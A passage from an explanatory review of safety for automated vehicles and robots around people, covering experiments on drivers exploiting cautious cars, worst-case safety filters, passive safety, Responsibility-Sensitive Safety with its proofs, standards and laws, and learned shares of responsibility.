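But the drivers had to estimate p from 15 encounters with each version of the car they met. If a driver simply counts how often the car stops, the estimate after 15 encounters has a standard deviation of about 0.13 at p = 0.6. That is more than the distance from 0.6 to 0.5, so many drivers would wrongly conclude that they should go. At p = 0.9, the standard deviation is about 0.08 and the distance to 0.5 is 0.4, so this mistake is much less likely. In the experiment, the car with p = 0.6 scored below zero on average, which was worse than the versions with p = 0.75 and p = 0.9, and worse than a car that always stopped would have done. Only about eight drivers met each version, but Karabag and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a leader can lose through such misjudgements, and the limit is lower for leaders that behave less randomly.

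The two experiments led to different conclusions because they rewarded different outcomes. The drone gained whenever a person hesitated, while the car at the junction lost heavily whenever a driver guessed wrong. Merging is more like the junction, since a wrong guess can hurt both sides.

### Bullying the cautious robot

People can learn to take advantage of a robot that always gives way. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, studied this with an online game in which a person and an automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. If they drove onto the bridge when it was the automated car's turn, the car backed off to avoid a collision.

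About 85% of participants bullied the car in this way at least once. In the control group, where the car was always cautious, all 16 people who bullied it did so again. One explained that the car was "completely submissive". In the other group, the car retaliated in the next round by blocking the bridge for about 18 seconds while sounding its horn, then went back to normal if the person stopped bullying it. Of the 31 people in this group who bullied the car, 17 did it again. The threat of retaliation deterred many of them, but the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the delay from that of the horn.

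Retaliation would be harder to use on a real road. A driver who cuts off one robotaxi may never meet that car again, so the fleet would have to recognise drivers and share records of what they did. Blocking a bridge would also punish everyone waiting behind the offender.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) argues for a milder threat. Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle should sometimes not yield, so that people who push in front risk an uncomfortably close approach or, very rarely, a collision. They tested this with 27 pedestrians, who each crossed 20 times in front of a real vehicle limited to 0.2 metres a second. The vehicle chose at random between full and half speed, with probabilities from a game-theoretic model. A person on board could cut the power at any time.

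Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, but this is weak evidence that they had an advantage, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close. The pedestrians involved in the three emergency stops said that they had been deliberately testing the person on board, and that they would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best on the assumption that they considered a "crash" no worse than losing three seconds. Soni and Fox think people may have been avoiding getting close to the vehicle as well as touching it, but the participants also had good reason to believe that it would not hit them.

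Evidence from real roads suggests that drivers may exploit cautious cars, but it does not settle the question. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses Waymo's recordings to compare 706 cut-ins by human drivers ahead of Waymo cars with 3,172 ahead of other human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres ahead of human drivers, and a difference remained when cases with similar speeds were compared. Gaps under 10 metres made up 68.0% of cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars and 51.8% of the others. But the most dangerous gaps, those under 5 metres, were rarer ahead of Waymo cars, at 9.1% against 14.4%.

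Some drivers may cut into smaller gaps ahead of a Waymo car because they expect it to give way, and others because they trust it to brake smoothly. Alhuraish and colleagues point out that Waymo cars also follow at a greater distance, which may create openings that human drivers would not leave. They interpret the larger speed differences ahead of Waymo cars as support for the idea that drivers exploit the cars. But most drivers who cut in were going faster than the Waymo car, so the gap was growing, which makes a short gap less dangerous. The data also do not track individual drivers over time, so they cannot show anyone learning to exploit the cars.

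The researchers recommend that automated cars allow at least 2 metres of extra room when someone might cut in. If the cars did this by following at a greater distance, they would also give other drivers more space to cut in, and the gaps drivers accept could change again.

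## Can a robot be safe whatever the people around it do?

A robot can avoid relying on predictions of people, which may be wrong, by preparing for the worst that anyone nearby could physically do. Engineers model this as a zero-sum game in which the person tries to cause a collision and the robot tries to prevent one. Solving the game gives a safe set, which contains the states from which the robot can always avoid a collision, and a safety filter, which keeps the robot inside that set.

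### Playing against a hostile person

Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. A negative margin counts as a failure. Let V(x) be the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot plays as well as it can and the person does as much harm as they can. (Higher values are better here, unlike the costs in the Bellman equation.) Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use the discrete-time form of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which in the notation of the merge example is

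V(x) = min { g(x), max over u_R of min over u_H of V(f(x, u_R, u_H)) }

Unlike the Bellman equation, which adds up costs over time, this equation counts only the worst moment, because keeping a comfortable distance for an hour does not make up for one collision.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor, g metres from a person who may rush at it. In each step, the robot can stay still or move 1 metre forward or back, and the person can advance up to 2 metres. A room with a door that the robot can shut is s metres behind it. If the robot retreats and the person charges, the gap between them shrinks by 1 metre a step for s steps, so the gap when the robot reaches the room is V = g − s. With g = 10 and s = 5, V is 5. Retreating keeps V at 5 or more whatever the person does. Staying still for one step can lower V by 2. Moving forward can lower it by 4, because the gap can shrink by 3 metres and the room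 is then 1 metre further away.

The safe set contains every state where V is at least zero. The safety filter checks each action the planner proposes against the person's worst response. If V would still be at least zero, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action that keeps V highest. At V = 5, the robot may move forward, since doing so cannot bring V below 1. At V = 1, the filter blocks both moving forward and staying put, so the robot has to retreat.

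The filter does not depend on how the planner works. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes such filters as able to safeguard any policy. According to *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023), every action is acceptable in continuous time until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set. If the robot acts in steps, the filter must intervene slightly earlier, because a single step can take the robot over the edge.

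The order of the max and the min in the equation means that at every step the robot chooses first and the person responds knowing its choice. If the robot has to dodge left or right, a hostile person can always block the side it picks. This advantage lasts for only one step. With ten steps a second, someone moving at 2 metres a second can gain at most 20 centimetres from it. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* shows that in continuous time the order makes no difference if the two sides' actions affect the motion separately.

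A robot that must commit to a whole plan before the person responds may find no safe plan in a situation where a robot that reacts at every step would be safe. Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, have the robot commit this way because it makes the game easier to solve approximately.

By the main theorem, a robot that starts in the safe set and obeys the filter will never fail. If V is at least zero now, the equation ensures that some action keeps it at least zero after the person's worst response. The robot is then still in the safe set, so the same argument applies at the next step. The safe set is also as large as possible, because no policy can guarantee safety from a state outside it.

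The theorem assumes that V is exact, that f describes the motion correctly, that the robot knows the current state, and that the person's actions stay within the assumed range. Engineers call a list of such conditions an operational design domain. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a "social contract" between the robot's operator, the public and policymakers.

### How fast can a car pass a pavement?

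If a car travelling at 10 metres a second takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it covers 5 metres before braking and 8.3 metres while braking, stopping after 13.3 metres and about 2.2 seconds. In that time, a person moving at 2 metres a second covers 4.3 metres, so someone 13 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side could reach the car's path before it stops. The danger zone is narrower close to the car, because someone 5 metres ahead has only half a second before the car arrives, enough to cover 1 metre.

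Now suppose that a pavement full of people runs alongside, y metres from the car's path, and that the car can protect them only by braking. The car must be at rest by the time anyone can reach its path. Its stopping time is 0.5 + v/6 seconds at speed v, and a person needs y/2 seconds, so the limit is

v ≤ 3y − 3

The car can drive at up to 6 metres a second if the pavement is 3 metres away, and up to 3 metres a second if it is 2 metres away. If the pavement is 1 metre away, the limit is zero, because in the worst case people can reach the car's path in half a second, before the car has begun to brake. Better brakes would not change this, but cutting the reaction time to 0.2 seconds would raise the limit to 1.8 metres a second, about the speed of a brisk walk.

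Human drivers pass crowded pavements much faster than this because they assume that nobody will jump out. Mobileye's engineers made a similar assumption in their driving rules after proving that no car in ordinary traffic can be safe no matter what the others do.

### Inevitable collisions and passive safety

A car that can only brake is already bound to hit a wall ahead if the wall is closer than the car's braking distance. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) named such situations, in which a robot eventually collides whatever path it takes. The region these states cover grows with the square of the speed, as the textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* illustrates. Doubling the car's speed from 10 to 20 metres a second increases its braking distance from 8.3 to 33.3 metres.

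*Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) considers a robot that allows for every movement the people around it could make. The area a person might occupy is a disc whose radius grows at their top speed. At 2 metres a second, someone in the middle of a round hall 100 metres across could be anywhere in it after 25 seconds. Since the robot has to avoid collisions forever, every state in the hall becomes an inevitable collision state, and the safe set is empty. The robot in the corridor avoided this only because it could shut a door. Mathematicians have proved that collisions are avoidable in some open spaces, for example when the robot is several times faster than everything around it, but these conditions rarely hold in practice.

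Fraichard's response was "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". He recommended passive safety, which guarantees that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) shows how a robot can achieve this by avoiding every state in which it would collide before stopping, however it braked. The robot has to consider only the time it needs to stop, so the growing discs no longer cover everything.

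The method requires only a limit on how fast others can move. It also covers people the robot can't see, by assuming that someone might come out at top speed from any point at the edge of its view. If a parked van could be hiding someone 1 metre from the car's path, the car can't pass it safely at any speed, just as it can't pass a pavement full of people.

Passive safety has two serious limitations. First, it can still be too strict. The pavement calculation used this standard, requiring only that the car be at rest before anyone could reach it, and the speed limit was still zero. Second, being at rest does not always protect people. If the delivery robot in West Hollywood had fully stopped by the time Mark Chaney's scooter hit it, it met the definition of passive safety. The robot on the kerb ramp in Pittsburgh also met it. Fraichard points out that no collisions would happen if everyone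 followed the same rule, and that people do generally try to avoid them. But this argument relies on people's cooperation, and a worst-case guarantee was supposed to hold without it.

### Narrowing what people might do

The car can drive past the pavement only if it rules out some of what people could do. If its designers assume that nobody will step out faster than 1 metre a second, people need at least a second to reach its path, and the car can drive at 3 metres a second. Christie and Losey let designers choose such limits directly. A robot that allows for a narrower range of human actions relies more on its predictions.

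Another approach changes the planner and leaves the filter as it is. *SHARP* (2021) describes a planner that considers how an unlikely human action could later trigger a disruptive emergency manoeuvre. It can then adjust its course early instead of driving normally until the filter takes over. In simulated driving with human trajectories recorded by Waymo, it outperformed a planner that ignored future overrides. The filter still guards against the same human actions, so the safety guarantee is unchanged, but the approach doesn't help a car beside a crowded pavement.

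*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) narrows the range of actions the robot considers, using what it learns during the encounter. In the paper's example, a car approaches someone who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can move along the crossing in either direction at up to 2 metres a second, while a rider can move at up to 8 metres a second but in only one direction. The car tracks the probability of each type and ignores the actions of any type whose probability is below a threshold, such as 0.2. It considers those actions again if the probability rises back above the threshold.

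Tian and colleagues' adaptive filter also ignored improbable actions, but the Deception Game includes the car's beliefs in the state x, so the car plans for how those beliefs may change, including how a hostile person might manipulate them. In one simulation, the person alternated between a pedestrian's movements and a rider's to hide which they were. The car turned left, which prompted the person to move in a way that revealed they were a pedestrian, and then passed safely on the other side.

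The guarantee now also assumes that the car never gives a low probability to every type that could explain the person's next action. Hu and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is false. They used a simplified version of the game with five variables, solved it accurately on a grid, and ran 1,000 simulations for each condition. In the "broken" condition, the car planned with a threshold of 0.2, but the person could use the actions of types to which the car gave a probability as low as 0.05.

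| How the car plans | Failures, assumption holds | Failures, assumption broken | Average time, assumption holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the most likely type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.49 s |
| Ignores types that are unlikely now | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.20 s |
| Guards against every type | 0% | 0% | 6.27 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 3.3% | 4.73 s |

In The Deception Game, the car saved about a quarter of the time that full caution added, without any failures, as long as the assumption held. When the assumption did not hold, the car failed about as often as one that ignored unlikely types.

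The full version has 18 variables, too many to solve on a grid, so Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. The Deception Game car failed in 5.7% of runs against a hostile person who kept to the assumption and in 36.4% against one who did not. Against a simulated person who was only trying to reach a goal, it failed in 0.5%. The car that guarded against every type failed in 22.3% of runs against the hostile person who kept to the assumption and in 8.1% against the one who did not, and in more than 80% of runs it either failed or ran out of time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a solution approximated by reinforcement learning has no theoretical guarantee.

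Learned limits also change what someone has to check before trusting the guarantee. A limit of 2 metres a second depends on how fast people can move, which anyone can test with a stopwatch. With a threshold on the car's beliefs, they have to check how well its software interprets people, and that may change with the place, the weather or the way people have learned to treat the car.

### How far has computation come?

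Until recently, engineers usually computed a safe set in advance, which took minutes or hours, and stored it for the robot to look up. If the road was more slippery than they had assumed, the stored set was wrong. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, made the calculation fast enough to repeat while a robot is moving. Their standard test involves two vehicles at fixed speeds, described by three variables for their relative position and heading. On a desktop graphics processor, with 51 grid points per variable, the program solved this problem 112 times a second. On an embedded computer suitable for a robot, it solved the problem 66 times a second with 41 points per variable and 35 times a second with 51.

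With four variables, the desktop processor computed 61 solutions a second using 31 grid points per variable, but only 4.5 a second using 51. Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods for problems with more than four variables. The two cars in the merge have eight variables between them. At the same speed per grid point, one solution with 31 points per variable would take more than four hours, and the table of values alone would fill over three terabytes. Each additional person adds more variables, so engineers often compute a safe set against one person at a time. However, a robot that can escape each of two people separately may not be able to escape both at once.

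These solutions are accurate to within the grid spacing. Faster, less precise arithmetic changed the classification of up to 0.1% of grid points in the four-variable games. Weekly and Bayen therefore advise treating a thin band along the edge of the safe set as uncertain. They haven't yet tested the program as a safety filter on a robot whose conditions change during a task.

Neural networks can handle many more variables, but they make mistakes. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained networks to approximate V by working backwards from the end of the game. In an artificial problem with 80 variables, chosen because its exact solution is available, their network classified about 2.1% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 25.6% for an earlier reinforcement-learning method.

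Another test had two simulated cars pass a stranded vehicle from opposite directions, a problem with ten variables. The learned policy failed in 286 of 100,000 runs, or about 0.3%. The runs began from ordinary traffic positions in which success was possible, and the cars had to coordinate, so the figure does not measure safety against a hostile driver. A physical model car with a top speed of 1.5 metres a second completed ten laps without hitting the track's walls when it used the learned filter, but crashed three times in its first lap without it.

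When V is only approximate, it also matters how early the filter intervenes, because a small error in V can make a last-moment filter act too late. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot with 36 state variables while a learned opponent pushed it with a force of up to 50 newtons. A filter that took over at the last moment kept the robot safe in 38% of 50 runs, compared with 16% for no filter.

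Their own filter limits how much of V the robot may use up in one step. Suppose the limit for the corridor robot is half of V. At V = 5, it may no longer move forward, because V could fall to 1, but it may stay put. At V = 3, it has to retreat. This leaves some margin if the estimate of V is slightly wrong. The filter kept the robot safe in all 50 runs, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

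Earlier intervention can also be more comfortable for people who share control with the filter. When Oh, Lidard and colleagues tested this with 83 people in a racing simulator, drivers felt more in control with a filter that made gradual corrections than with one that took over at the last moment. The gradual filter was also at least as robust.

### When does a learned safe set still give a guarantee?

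A network that estimates V doesn't guarantee safety on its own, no matter how well it does in tests. The theorem requires an exact V, and a robot that relies on an estimate may enter a state it can't escape.

Engineers can get a weaker guarantee by testing the network on a large random sample of states. When Feng and colleagues did this for the problem with two cars, their network classified 4.99% of all states as safe, and the tests certified a region covering 3.76%. (In most states failure is unavoidable, for example because a car is already speeding towards an obstacle.) At most 1% of the states in the certified region lead to failure, and the chance that this bound is wrong is at most one in ten billion. But 1% is a lot for a car that passes through thousands of states a day, and people's behaviour could lead the car to those states more often than random sampling would.

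A robot can still have the full worst-case guarantee if it checks the network's outputs while running. Earlier filters described by Oh, Lidard and colleagues treat a learned controller as an untrusted fallback. Before the robot carries out an action, a separate program calculates everywhere the robot could end up if it took that action and then followed the fallback until it was safe. If no allowed human action could cause a collision along the way, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, it carries out the last fallback that passed the check. Errors in the network then don't make the robot unsafe, although a poor network makes it stop more often.

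The check has to cover every allowed human action. Simulating the fallback against a single learned opponent is faster, but a real person may do something that opponent never tried. The check also cannot make a worst-case guarantee easier to meet. If a pavement full of people is 1 metre away, every fallback that relies on braking fails the check, however slowly the robot is moving.

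## What can be guaranteed if others are assumed to behave reasonably?

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has vehicles in front, behind and on both sides, so it cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) used this case in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* to show that no car in traffic can be guaranteed never to crash. Avoiding such positions would mean leaving the car parked, because they arise on any highway with more than two lanes. The three Mobileye engineers therefore promised only that their car would never cause a crash and would make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

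They wanted to prove this promise because road tests would take too long. Their target was one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. Checking it would take about 30 billion miles, over a hundred times what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. (They also distrusted simulators, since one that is accurate for one driving policy may be wrong about another.)

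Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or RSS, turns a principle of tort law into mathematics. Under the duty of care, people whose actions could harm others must take reasonable care. RSS interprets this as five rules for drivers:

1. Stay far enough back not to run into the car ahead.
2. Do not change lanes so close to another car that its driver cannot react in time.
3. Do not insist on having priority when someone else fails to give way.
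4. Allow for road users who may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would lead to a different one.

A robot can take care and still make others adjust. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that lets a car change lanes only if everyone else could carry on undisturbed, because a car following it would block traffic. A car that first predicts what others will do and then plans around them follows roughly that rule.

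### The safe distance

The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. The follower's distance is safe if it can stop without hitting the leader even when the leader suddenly brakes as hard as the rules allow. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ the follower's response time. During that time the follower may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b_r or harder. The leader brakes at no more than b_f. The minimum safe distance is then

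d = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)}

The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the leader's braking distance, which the follower can also use.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the follower may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared while responding. If the leader may brake at up to 8 metres per second squared and the follower is guaranteed to brake at only 4, then d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. If the follower is also guaranteed to brake at 8, the third term falls to 27.6 and d to 12.8 metres. The table adds two variations. The shorter response time comes from a set of example values in Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the method.

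| Response time | Follower's assured braking (m/s²) | Leader's hardest braking (m/s²) | Safe distance | As driving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 | 8 | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| 0.3 s | 4 | 8 | 34.1 m | 1.7 s |
| 0.5 s | 8 | 8 | 12.8 m | 0.6 s |
| 0.5 s | 4 | No limit | 65.4 m | 3.3 s |

The guarantee depends on the assumed numbers. If the follower keeps a gap of 12.8 metres and the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s², the follower can hit it at about 9 metres a second.

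### Why the rule works

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the distance is less than d. The follower must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the distance is still unsafe, it must not set off. The leader's only duty is not to brake harder than b_f.

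The proof that the follower never hits the leader is by induction. The follower starts at rest and sets off only when the distance is safe. Suppose it has not crashed so far and the distance is safe now. If the distance stays safe forever, there is no crash, because the gap would have to become unsafe before it reached zero. Otherwise, the gap shrinks to d at some moment and the proper response begins. By the definition of d, the follower can now stop in time even if the leader brakes at b_f. It therefore avoids a crash, stopping and waiting if necessary, until the distance is safe again and the same argument applies.

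The same reasoning keeps a robot inside its safe set in the game against a hostile person. Here, though, the opponent must obey a braking limit that may be lower than the car's physical limit.

On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are close both lengthwise and sideways. RSS defines a safe sideways distance similarly and calls a situation dangerous when both distances are unsafe. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that drifts toward one alongside it must stop drifting, and a car that comes up too close behind another must brake. Each car works out its response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. At junctions, one route has priority, but a car with a green light and room to stop must still brake for a car stuck in the junction.

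Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions if every road user follows these rules, even when some cannot see each other. They call this result "utopia". Hasuo describes RSS as a set of contracts in which each car assumes that the others act responsibly and guarantees that it will too, but many drivers on real roads have never heard of RSS.

### Checking the proofs

The original proofs were written by hand. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, restated part of the model more precisely and found several inconsistencies. They also noted that the model assumes each car always knows the others' exact speeds. In the example with a safe distance of 12.8 metres, overestimating the leader's speed by 1 metre a second would cut the calculated distance to 10.25 metres. None of the nine automatic verification tools they considered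 could express the problem.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that a person can guide, to give machine-checked proofs that the lengthwise distances prevent collisions, both for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. It also proves that starting any closer could lead to a crash, so the distances are as short as possible. The paper leaves the sideways case for later work. The lengthwise proofs do not easily extend to that case, because a car has to stop before it can reverse but can change from drifting left to drifting right without stopping.

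The proofs hold only under their stated conditions. Hasuo's version requires the follower's assured braking to be gentler than the leader's hardest braking, which matters when a car follows a heavy lorry. Suppose the lorry is travelling at 20 metres a second and can brake at no more than 4, while the car behind is travelling at 30 and brakes at 8 after half a second at constant speed. The formula gives a minimum gap of 21.25 metres because it compares only where the two vehicles stop. But the car is faster than the lorry for the first 3.5 seconds and would gain 23.5 metres in that time, so it hits the lorry while both are moving. The formula still works if the two braking rates are equal, as in the 12.8-metre example.

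Proving that a rule is safe also doesn't prove that a car is safe, because the car's planner may contain large neural networks that nobody can verify. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) addresses this with a design in which the complex planner drives while the RSS condition holds, and a simple controller takes over to make the proper response when the condition fails. This is a safety filter that uses a formula in place of the value V. But each RSS rule covers one type of scenario, so engineers need many of them. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extended the proofs to intersections. Hasuo notes that the complex planner has to handle scenarios that no rule covers as well as it can.

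### Who decides what is reasonable?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in setting the parameters, since a high limit for the leader's braking is more likely to hold but leads to very defensive driving. They want regulators to choose the values and to vary them for rain, ice and different vehicles. Every manufacturer would then use the same assumptions, but those assumptions could still fail. For example, a leading car that runs into a stationary lorry stops far more sharply than any brakes could stop it.

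Whether a cut-in counts as acceptable or reckless can depend on how hard the car behind is assumed to brake. Suppose a driver travelling at 22 metres per second moves in ahead of a car travelling at 20. With the same response time and acceleration as before, the safe distance is 7.6 metres if the car behind can be relied on to brake at 8 metres per second squared, and 35.1 metres if it can be relied on for only 4. The median gap in front of Waymo cars in the cut-in study was 7.58 metres, at a mix of speeds.

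After a cut-in, the car has to restore its safe distance, which may make room for another driver to cut in. If its safe distance is 40.4 metres and another car travelling at the same speed enters 10 metres ahead, it has to drop back about 30 metres. This delays it by only 1.5 seconds, so for a single cut-in, the usual complaint that a cautious car would never get anywhere is exaggerated. The more serious problem is that the car is closer than its safe distance until it has finished dropping back. Under RSS, a reckless driver would be to blame for a crash during that time, but the car's passengers could still be hurt.

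Under RSS, a car's assumptions about pedestrians depend on the type of road. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority. If someone standing in the road has a half-second delay and accelerates and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, they could move 50 centimetres before stopping, so a car must be able to stay at least that far from where they were standing. On a road where cars have priority, the car may assume that people will stay on the pavement, so it can pass a crowded pavement at normal speed, which the worst-case calculation did not allow. If someone steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

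Assuming reasonable behaviour is harder to defend when the car cannot see the person. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not jump out. The car in the pavement example needs about 2.2 seconds to stop from 10 metres a second. If someone may be hidden 1 metre from its path, it can be sure of stopping before they reach the path only if people emerge at less than half a metre a second, well below walking pace. RSS allows the assumed speeds to vary from place to place, so a regulator could choose higher ones near a school. But if people may emerge at 1 metre a second, the car is again limited to 3 metres a second, and this would apply on the many streets lined with parked cars.

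### Blame and harm

Roohi and colleagues point out that RSS is designed to prevent only the crashes for which the car would be blamed. People can still be injured in other crashes. RSS's fifth rule partly addresses this by requiring a car to brake or swerve to avoid a crash that someone else is about to cause, but only if it can find a manoeuvre that follows the other rules and would avoid the crash if the other driver kept driving the same way.

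A car can also contribute to a crash between two other cars. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated some of the RSS rules into deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions. They concluded that RSS allows this because each car considers only its own possible collisions, with one other vehicle at a time. For example, a car that brakes repeatedly may make the driver behind do the same, until a third car hits the second.

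The argument for considering vehicles in pairs is that it makes the rules consistent and quick to check. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached too fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out the fourth and fifth rules, which they considered too vague to formalise. The fifth forbids a car from causing a second crash while avoiding the first, but it does not cover needless braking when no crash is imminent, so their objection still applies.

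Under RSS, it is not always clear who is to blame for a crash. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the car behind sees the vehicle too late and hits it. RSS allows the driver behind to assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever lies ahead. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision. Without this assumption, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 10 metres per second squared would have to stay 45 metres back, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider unrealistic on highways. Adding half a second to respond brings this to 60 metres, which is the two-second gap that Britain's Highway Code recommends on fast roads, though many drivers leave less.

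### What standards and laws require

For a set of common driving situations, the engineering standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model such as RSS must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, including how hard they may brake or accelerate. It does not set the values, so two manufacturers could both comply even if one assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared and the other assumes a limit of 9. The standard makes it easier for a regulator to see and question these choices.

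UN Regulation No. 157, which has applied to automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, uses similar language but also sets some numerical limits. A system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a crash if the time to collision is more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds and the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second. If the speeds differ by 10 metres per second, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026.

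Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

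Like RSS, these legal standards do not require safety against every physically possible action. But they do not excuse a car merely because someone else broke a rule. A careful driver expects some people to cut in too closely and some children to run into the road, so a crash can be foreseeable even when another person is to blame. Compliance with RSS would be useful evidence that a car drives carefully, but a court or regulator could still ask whether the RSS assumptions were careful enough for that street.

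### Splitting the duty to avoid a collision

RSS divides responsibility by rules, such as making the car behind keep its distance. Control barrier functions can divide it by amounts. A control barrier function h(x) is a safety margin that is positive in safe states, and the controller limits how fast it may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

The constant k sets how cautious the limit is. As the margin gets smaller, it must shrink more slowly, and at zero it must not shrink at all.

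Suppose a robot and a person approach each other in a corridor at speeds u_R and u_H, and the safety margin h is the distance between them minus 1 metre. The margin shrinks at u_R + u_H, so the condition is u_R + u_H ≤ k·h. If k is 0.5 per second and h is 4 metres, their combined speed must not exceed 2 metres a second. If the person could walk at 2 metres a second, a robot that plans for the worst case has to stand still. If the two share responsibility equally, each may move at up to 1 metre a second.

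Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, allow unequal shares. In the corridor, their conditions become

u_R ≤ ½k·h − γ_R and u_H ≤ ½k·h − γ_H

A positive γ means an agent does more than half of the avoiding, and a negative γ means it does less. Adding the two conditions gives u_R + u_H ≤ k·h − (γ_R + γ_H). If γ_R + γ_H is zero or more, the original condition holds and the margin never reaches zero. Robots that all run the same avoidance program can agree on such a split in advance, but a robot cannot do this with a stranger.

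If each agent expects the other to do more, their shares can add up to less than the whole. Suppose γ_R and γ_H are both −0.5. At h = 4, each moves at 1.5 metres a second, so they approach at 3 metres a second instead of 2. Both slow down as the margin shrinks, but they are still approaching at 1 metre a second when it reaches zero after about 2.2 seconds, even though each has kept to its own condition throughout. This is the continuous version of the merge in which both cars go because each expects the other to yield.

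### Learning the shares from drivers

Cosner and colleagues estimated the shares from recordings of traffic in Boston. They assumed that drivers satisfied the condition for some unknown γ, and looked for the largest values consistent with the recordings. The learned model assigned more responsibility to a following car than to the car in front, and a large share to a car waiting at an intersection while another crossed.

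They then used three versions of the condition as safety filters in 120 simulated ten-second scenarios. They added 1 metre per second squared to the planner's acceleration to make it drive irresponsibly.

| Filter | Scenarios with a safety violation | Time off the road | Distance score | Violations by human drivers in held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.83% | 1.48% | 290 | 44.0% |
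| Equal shares | 2.50% | 0.59% | 309 | 8.1% |
| Learned shares | 0.83% | 0.54% | 308 | 9.5% |

The learned shares matched the worst-case filter on safety and came close to equal shares on distance. But the safety figures correspond to only one of the 120 scenarios for the learned shares and the worst-case filter, and three for equal shares, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The last column matters more for the guarantee, because the proof requires everyone to do their share, and human drivers fell short of the learned shares in almost a tenth of the held-out data.

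Inferring a duty from what people do is also hard. A driver who slows down may be making room for someone or may want to go more slowly. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as willingness to depart from what one would otherwise have done. To measure this, they had to assume a formula for what each driver wanted, and errors in that formula would distort the estimated shares of responsibility.

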